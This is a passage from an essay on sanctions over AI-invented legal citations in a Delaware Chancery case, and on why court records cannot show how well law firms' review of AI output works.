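Rollo's correction is harder to explain than the original error. By then he knew that the brief contained invented quotations and which ones the defendants had identified. Yet the corrected brief only removed the quotation marks. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for example, for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have a personal financial stake in it. Will found nothing like that in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. The defendants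 also pointed out similar problems in the plaintiffs' earlier summary judgment papers.

Ignorance can't explain this, and neither can the cost of a database at a large corporate firm. Haste might explain it, because Rollo filed the correction a day after the complaint. He may also have been so sure of his argument that he saw the errors as a matter of punctuation. That would fit his insistence the next day that the authorities supported his argument.

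Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that Rollo and the firm apologized and asked Will not to impose sanctions. Rollo later accepted full responsibility. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not require him to take an AI ethics course, which she considered redundant because he had taken several and taught the subject.

She did not penalize the firm. Delaware's version of Rule 11 excuses a firm only in exceptional circumstances, and she accepted that the policy and training qualified. Sparing a firm that tried to prevent the error seems fair, but it also gives firms a reason to adopt policies whether or not they work. In *Withers*, Williams's firm also had a policy, and Aycock treated Williams's disregard of it as evidence of bad faith. A written policy can therefore shift blame from the firm to the individual lawyer even if it doesn't lead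 anyone to check the citations.

### What about the reviews that worked?

*Leiske* doesn't show that training and policies are useless. The firm's other trained employees may have deleted many invented cases from drafts, and no court would have had any reason to mention them. Fortune (2025) calls the cases that reach the courts outliers and argues that most lawyers who use AI do verify its output. That may well be right, but the court record can neither confirm nor refute it.

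The documented cases can show how a firm's review fails but not how often, because courts see only the invented citations that reviewers miss. Suppose that AI tools put 1,000 invented citations into one firm's drafts in a year and its reviewers remove 99% of them. At another firm, the tools invent only 20 and the reviewers remove half. Courts would see ten invented citations from each firm, although the first firm's review works far better.

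Law firms hold the missing figures. Many keep successive drafts of a brief, so they could count the citations that reviewers removed because the case did not exist. They could also plant a few invented cases in internal drafts to see whether reviewers find them, as long as someone removes any that reviewers miss before filing. Firms with poor results would have little reason to publish them, so a regulator or malpractice insurer might be better placed to collect the figures.
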